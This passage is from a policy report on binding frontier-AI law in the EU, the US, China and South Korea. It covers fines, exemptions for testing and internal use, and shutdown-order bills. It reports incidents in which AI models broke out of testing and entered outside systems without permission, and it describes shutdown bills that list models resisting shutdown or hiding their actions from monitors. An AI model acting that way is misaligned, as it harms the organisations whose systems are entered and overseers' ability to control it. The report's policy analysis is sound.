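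If a provider refuses a request made under Article 93, the European Commission may fine it under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaches its duties under Article 55, gives misleading information or denies access for an evaluation. A company that sells an app for making fake nude pictures faces a higher maximum percentage than one that fails to control a systemic risk. Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must show intent or negligence, send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 does not provide for prison sentences.

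### Before release, and inside the company

The Act does not ban the training of any model. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on sale. On a plain reading, a company could train a superintelligence in the EU without any obligations to the AI Office, provided it neither sold the system nor put it to use.

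The Act also covers the development of models. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, treat a model's lifecycle as beginning at "the start of the large pre-training run", the long first phase of training. The duty to notify can also arise before training is complete.

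These passages are consistent if the duties depend on an intention to sell. A company preparing a model for Europe would then have to manage the model's risks from the first day of training, while a company with no such plan would have no duties under the Act. The Act would therefore not cover the kind of secret project that most worries supporters of a ban. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

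A developer can use a model for its own research months before any customer sees it, and the AI Act may cover this internal use. The European Commission's *General AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer could not rely on it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also concludes that internal systems can fall under the Act. It reads the separate exclusion for scientific research narrowly, since that exclusion covers only systems developed and put into service solely for research.

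This protection is weaker for models run outside the EU. The Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use requires that the use be "in the Union", so the Act may not cover a company that runs an unreleased model only in San Francisco. The Act also covers a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. No court has decided whether a new model that was designed with the help of an unreleased one and then sold in Europe counts as the unreleased model's output.

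The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. A government project to build superintelligence for defence alone would be exempt. If a model is sold to both the public and an army, the Act still covers its civilian use.

The incidents of summer 2026 led to a dispute over the exclusion for testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner's configuration error gave it real internet access. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026)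 also reported that lawyers dispute this.

The lawyers have the stronger argument if the model was not yet on sale in Europe. The exclusion applies until a model is placed on the market or put into service, and an escape does not count as either. Article 2(8) does not extend the exclusion to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an unplanned break-in hardly fits that definition. The Commission's case is stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe at the time, because the exclusion covers only work done before release. The Commission could then treat the incident as evidence that the provider had assessed the risks badly.

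### Enforcement since August 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model, and there was no report that it had ordered one to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its powers over these providers began on 2 August, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes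 such requests as legally binding, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring one.

The Commission took a harder public line in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A system that depends on providers' reports will therefore miss incidents that the providers do not notice.

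The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is studying the answers. Formal investigations could bring retaliation from Washington, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

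## American state laws and federal bills that stop short of a ban

American companies build most of the world's leading AI models, but Congress has passed no law that restricts how they develop or release them. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Legislators in California and New York first tried to forbid companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the laws they ended up with require disclosure and let the company decide whether to release the model. Several bills in Congress would go further and let federal officials test frontier models or order a developer to stop.

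### The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models

*SB 1047*, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, contained the broadest version of the ban. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers could not have released such a model, or a modified copy of it, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", which roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

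The bill did not define "unreasonable". The word comes from negligence law, where a court weighs the likelihood and size of a harm against the benefits of the activity and the cost of precautions. The developer would have made that judgement itself and could have released the model without anyone's permission. The state's attorney general could then have disputed the judgement in court. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

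Other clauses would have produced evidence for such a case. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, and the developer's safety protocol would have had to set out the conditions for a full shutdown. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

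Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10^26 operations but no ban on release, so the threshold alone cannot explain the veto.

Developers had objected to SB 1047's ban because they could not predict how a court would judge a risk that nobody knew how to measure. The inconclusive results of Anthropic's biological tests later supported that objection. But without a ban, a company can find a serious risk, publish the finding and release the model anyway. The disagreement is over whether developers should bear much of the burden of that uncertainty, as they would have under SB 1047, or whether the public should, as it does under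 a disclosure law.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages would have given for a model that cost $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely and omits the first version's ban.

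### What the state laws require

Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This requirement is all that remains of the ban on release, and it sets no standard for the decision itself.

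California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is already public. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, as summarized in the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

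A developer that promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk would violate SB 53 by releasing one. However, it can change the framework first if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

| Text | Developers covered | Harm | Duty concerning release | Maximum fine |
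|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Do not release or use a model that poses an unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, New York (as passed in June 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations; developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
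| SB 53, California (in force) | Models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Publish how release decisions are made | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (final) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two laws differ mainly in how fast a developer must report a serious incident. California generally allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, a closely related law, adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its own framework, which readers can't detect from the published document.

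The fines are small for companies of this size. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 1 per cent of the training cost, while SB 1047 would have allowed 10 per cent for a first violation. A company might comply to protect its reputation, but the fine alone would rarely make it delay a valuable product.

### Federal testing as a condition of release

Four federal texts would let companies build frontier AI on conditions. None had become law by early December 2026.

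| Text | Developers covered | Main condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department testing | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems whose computing power would cost over $100 million; operators earning at least $500 million a year from them | Keep the ability to shut the system down; obey emergency orders | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for breaching the rules on orders |
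| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Publish, report and submit to audits; obey emergency orders | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison, for defying an order |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; hire licensed auditors twice a year | Up to $1 million a day |

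In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced systems, partly in secret, for dangers such as loss of control. Testers would have to try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those of real attackers. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and publishing a model's weights would count as deployment. A summary by the bill tracker LegisLetter gives the threshold for an advanced system as 10^26 operations.

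Despite its ban on deployment, the bill does not require approval before release. A developer must take part in the testing, but its model does not have to pass. The department would write a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. It would have no power to refuse a release, so a company that had cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests.

The bill's larger purpose is to prepare for a later law. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has two cosponsors, one from each party, and remains in the Senate Commerce Committee.

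### Orders to shut a model down

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large operators to keep the technical means to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those means, in proportion to the danger. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

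*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower. The Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", and so could not act on a worrying test result alone. Some of the listed incidents, such as a model hiding its actions, could still come before any physical harm.

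The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could claim this exclusion for July's break-in at Hugging Face. The government could respond that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. On a strict reading, it would not cover a laboratory's most advanced system until that system went on sale, because an unreleased model earns no revenue. An order also could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

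The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The European Commission, by contrast, can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market but not to stop training one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led a group of six sponsors who introduced the bill on the same day as Lieu's, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

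An emergency order would begin as a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. Once the order was issued, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so if both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

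The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless it specified otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could evade the order by transferring the model's abilities to a new one. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

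The Secretary of Commerce would not have to use this power. The president can dismiss the Secretary, so a president who opposed restrictions could keep the power from being used. Section 8 would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not use general emergency powers to act faster on that ground. The American bill to ban superintelligence (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would not depend on a finding of such a risk.

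### How the FRONTIER Act measures risk

The FRONTIER Act's routine duties depend on a company's AI spending and revenue. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model by the time it is released and report serious incidents to the government. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Those with spending of at least $10 billion and revenue above $5 billion would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold nothing would have only the duties that apply to every developer, although an emergency order could still apply to it.

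This assessment uses a standard similar to SB 1047's "unreasonable risk", but defines it. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. The definition sets no upper limit on the danger, so a very profitable model could pass even if the danger were very large.

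The verifier could recommend changes and give an opinion on the company's response, but could not block a release. If it found that a model failed the standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. That referral can lead to an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which might encourage leniency. To limit this, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected.

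Under the bill, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This looks like a mistake, because training methods become more efficient and a future model might be just as dangerous with less computation. Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Preemption of state laws

Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It contained no emergency orders. For three years, it would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized",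 a word the draft does not define.

The federal duties would also have lapsed after three years. Companies would have had a year to publish their first frameworks and hire auditors, so the system would have operated for about two years before Congress had to renew it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. After the moratorium failed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution.

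Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. One backer of the FRONTIER Act praised its "single, clear national standard" in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and argued that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The burden of differing state laws is also easy to overstate for frontier models, since only a few very large companies build them and New York's law now closely matches California's.

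The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's, but it has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. However, a state could argue that the word "new" leaves its existing law in force, and a court would have to settle the point.

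The clause would also bar states from requiring certification or other approval before release if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. A flat ban like the one in SB 1047 is harder to classify. It requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, so the wording of the three areas would still let a state pass one. A company would cite another passage, which protects state laws on the use of AI only if they place no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's release. But that passage only describes what the section leaves alone and forbids nothing itself, so the state would have the better argument. If the state is right, the FRONTIER Act would displace the disclosure laws that states have passed but still allow the stricter law that California's governor vetoed.

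The FRONTIER Act is better than the June draft for someone who wants stronger limits on frontier AI. It would take away the states' power to demand reports and audits, but it would give the federal government a power to stop development, which none of the three states has. This would be a bad exchange if no Secretary of Commerce ever used that power.

### The president and the companies

The administration prefers voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June a few days before the draft appeared, excludes mandatory licensing. Congress could override the order by statute, so the exclusion matters mainly as an indication of which bills Trump would refuse to sign.

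The voluntary White House Accord of September has a similar effect. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, among other measures. Opponents of legislation can cite the accord as proof that the industry is already acting. Supporters can reply that the companies have accepted outside audits in principle, so a law requiring them should add little burden. AP notes that the accord also left open the possibility of future regulation.

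### The votes needed for a federal law

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. A bill needs a simple majority in the House, but in the Senate a minority can block a vote by filibuster, and ending one takes 60 of the 100 senators for most bills. A party with 51 senators would therefore need nine from the other party. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 senators, so a party with 51 senators would need 16 from the other party. Trump holds the veto until January 2029.

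Senators can pass some budget measures by simple majority, but their rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A duty to test AI models would probably be excluded. Sponsors could instead attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defence bill, which a president is less willing to veto. The National Law Review expects AI measures to need either bipartisan support to pass as standalone bills or attachment to a bill of this kind. It argues that the filibuster favours bipartisan proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and rates measures on children's online safety and chip exports as the most likely to pass.

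The new majorities will have more effect in committees, where Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and will be able to subpoena executives and documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but the companies can decline unless a subpoena or statute compels them. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Her committee handles Hawley's bill, so the bill could finally get a hearing. Preemption has become much less likely because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

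Democrats disagree on what those rules should be, with proposals ranging from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a bank's. Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person, without displacing state law. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, has won a seat in the House and proposes safety standards with independent verification and fines, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a stricter bill that would prohibit models capable of designing their own successors until federal safeguards are in place.

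The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce it and the other bills in January. In early December, AP found no clear agreement on which ideas could become law or on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

Public opinion favours regulation. In an October survey reported by the National Law Review, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more of it, and in a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or construction near their homes. None of the three polls measured support for a particular bill, or whether people would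 still support it if it delayed products they use.

The polls could still influence Republicans who face voters in 2028. Some have already joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". But Trump still regards the industry as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. Unless he changes his mind or a third of his party's senators break with him, a federal law on frontier models will probably have to be one he can accept.

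## Binding AI law in China and South Korea

In China, a company needs official clearance before it offers a generative AI service to the public. No American or European law places this condition on frontier models. South Korea's law is closer to California's. Developers can release a model without permission, but those that train the largest systems must manage the risks and report to a ministry.

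### Filing a service in China

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The Measures are binding, and a company that breaks them can lose its service. They are not a statute, however, so the agencies can rewrite them without a vote in the National People's Congress. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a survey of the world's legislatures, also describes the Measures as not a formal legislative act, but its term for them, "administrative guideline", understates their force.

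Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated by AGORA, requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators have read this phrase broadly, and it plainly covers a chatbot that anyone can question about politics. Providers include companies that supply a model through a programming interface, so the duty can fall on model developers as well as app makers. More than 300 services had completed the filing by March 2025.

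The Measures do not describe the test itself. A technical standard of February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, set out how a company should conduct it. The company had to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It then had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. A separate set held questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95 per cent of those it was asked. To identify models that refused too often, another set held ordinary questions, of which the model could refuse no more than 5 per cent. The company sent its results to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which could test the model itself before passing the file to Beijing.

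In practice, a filing is more than a notice, because officials can decline to accept it. The Measures set no deadline for their decision and provide no appeal. A company whose filing fails can change its model and try again. If it launches the service anyway, the authorities can order it to correct the violation, and they can suspend the service if it refuses or if the case is serious. For services offered from abroad, Article 20 lets the internet regulator have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking them. China has run a blocking system for decades, but New Zealand would have to build one to keep foreign models out.

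### Content and capability

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use" generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model that can break into computer networks without human help, run it inside the company and offer it to customers abroad without filing anything under the Measures. The European Union's AI Act arguably covers some internal use of the most capable models, but the Chinese exemption explicitly includes "use". Article 7 requires providers to train on lawfully obtained data and build on lawfully obtained models, but it does not limit a model's capabilities.

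If the laboratory then offered the model to the Chinese public, officials would mainly check what it wrote. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise find that the Measures target the risks of public-facing services, particularly the safety of their content. A model that refused to discuss hacking could pass such a test even if it was very good at hacking. Content rules and capability rules overlap when the danger lies in an answer, such as instructions for making a poison, but not when a system acts on its own, as OpenAI's models did in July.

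There is some evidence that Chinese regulators are paying more attention to dangerous capabilities, though China's steps so far do little to restrict developers. In September 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published the second version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving how it monitors and assesses AI risks. Unlike the Measures, it came from the legislature, but it gives developers no specific duty to test for those risks. In September 2026 China also agreed to a dialogue on AI with the United States.

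China could tighten its rules faster than most countries. Article 16 requires the agencies to write rules for different types and grades of service, and Article 17 leaves the content of the security assessment to other state provisions. The agencies could therefore add a test of hacking or biological knowledge to the filing process without a new law. Article 19 would help them because it requires providers to explain their models and training data to inspectors and give technical assistance. Training and internal use would remain outside the system unless the agencies also removed the exemption in Article 2.

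The newest binding rules, in force since 15 July 2026, still concern how a service treats its users. They apply to human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as companions or partners. The draft that the internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to intervene when someone showed signs of dependence or talked of suicide. It also required a security assessment for services that reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Because these thresholds are based on user numbers, a far more capable model with few users would not reach them.

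China has made little progress towards a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Some delegates to the annual political meetings in March 2025 asked for a dedicated law, mostly in response to deepfakes, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. In May 2026, the Union still listed the 2023 Measures as the country's comprehensive framework.

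### South Korea's AI Basic Act

In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged many competing bills. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending, the labelling of AI-generated material, and the safety of high-performance systems. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models had already begun to apply in August 2025, so the title's "first in world" is an overstatement.

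Article 32 applies to high-performance systems, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European figure and the same as California's. The 10,000 chips that could perform 10^25 operations in about a month would need more than nine months to reach it. A system must also meet other conditions to fall under the rules. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft safety notice that adds risk-based criteria, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, mentions the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

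*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, criticizes compute thresholds as crude. This combination partly addresses that criticism. The extra criteria can exempt a harmless system above the threshold, but they cannot bring in a dangerous one below it, which the European Commission can do under the AI Act.

It is also unclear how many systems the Korean rules cover. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the standard. That was doubtful if the standard meant computation alone, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

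The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Under the draft notice, the operator's first report is due three months after confirmation that the system is covered, and further reports are due every year. The operator must also report within a month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. The deadline for incidents falls between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days.

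None of these duties requires the ministry's consent before release. The Act also prohibits no AI practices, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* points out, whereas the EU's AI Act bans some uses. It exempts systems developed and deployed solely for defence or national security. A company that trained a system but offered it to nobody would also have a good argument that it was exempt, because the Act defines a developer as a business that develops and provides AI systems.

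### Orders, fines and the grace period

If the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect a company's premises, demand documents and order the company to stop the violation. The fine for defying such an order is at most 30 million won (about $21,000), compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Act provides fines for ignoring an order, failing to tell users about AI and failing to appoint a local representative. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore receive an order first and be fined only if it ignored it.

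A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or it had a million daily users in Korea. The representative deals with the ministry on the company's behalf and submits its safety reports.

For now the ministry is hardly using these powers. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), so companies have had to comply since January 2026. But it has deferred investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. Asia News Network reports that the government may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions. The Act has therefore produced almost no evidence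 on whether its safety duties change what developers do.

When the ministry published its draft decree for the AI Basic Act, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned that it would hurt competitiveness, according to Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*. For frontier models, the civil society groups' complaint is more convincing, because the fines are small. Ten months after the law took effect, a lawyer quoted by 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, said that it was still unclear who bore which duties, and that the law lacked procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

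South Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from the conservative legislator Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This would bring Korean law closer to regulating capability, although the power to manage a model may not include the power to forbid it. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Neither bill had passed by early August.

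South Korea's government wants few new burdens on companies. On 6 November its national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should normally amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify current duties instead of adding to them. But it promised fast legislation on dangers to life or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle. It also plans a separate law for defence and national security, which could fill the largest gap in the Act. A task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Nothing in the announcement suggests that these will include a ban.

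South Korea also intends to build its own frontier model. The science ministry plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on it from March 2027, partly by taking a state shareholding, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). The same ministry enforces Article 32, so if the project succeeds, the ministry will have to judge the safety of a model in which the state has invested, and a strict order would delay its own programme. The Basic Act makes the ministry responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. The Act's table of contents, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), lists 17 articles on developing AI technology and industry and ten on ethics and trust.

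### Other national AI laws

Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have passed general AI laws since the spring of 2025, but none of these laws bans AI systems for reaching a particular level of capability. Japan's law, passed in May 2025, mainly promotes research and use. It lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but contains no penalties. Kazakhstan's law, signed in November 2025, bans systems for purposes such as manipulating people or scoring their social behaviour, much as the AI Act does. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems by risk and bans certain harmful uses.

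The bills that the Inter-Parliamentary Union listed in May 2026 follow the same pattern. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that would strictly regulate high-risk systems and create an authority to supervise them, and the lower house was still considering it. In October 2025, Chile's lower house passed a bill that classifies systems by risk, and it was before the Senate. Bahrain's upper chamber approved a 38-article law that would prohibit altering people's content without their consent. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act included criminal penalties for reckless use of AI, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

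## The British bill to prohibit superintelligence

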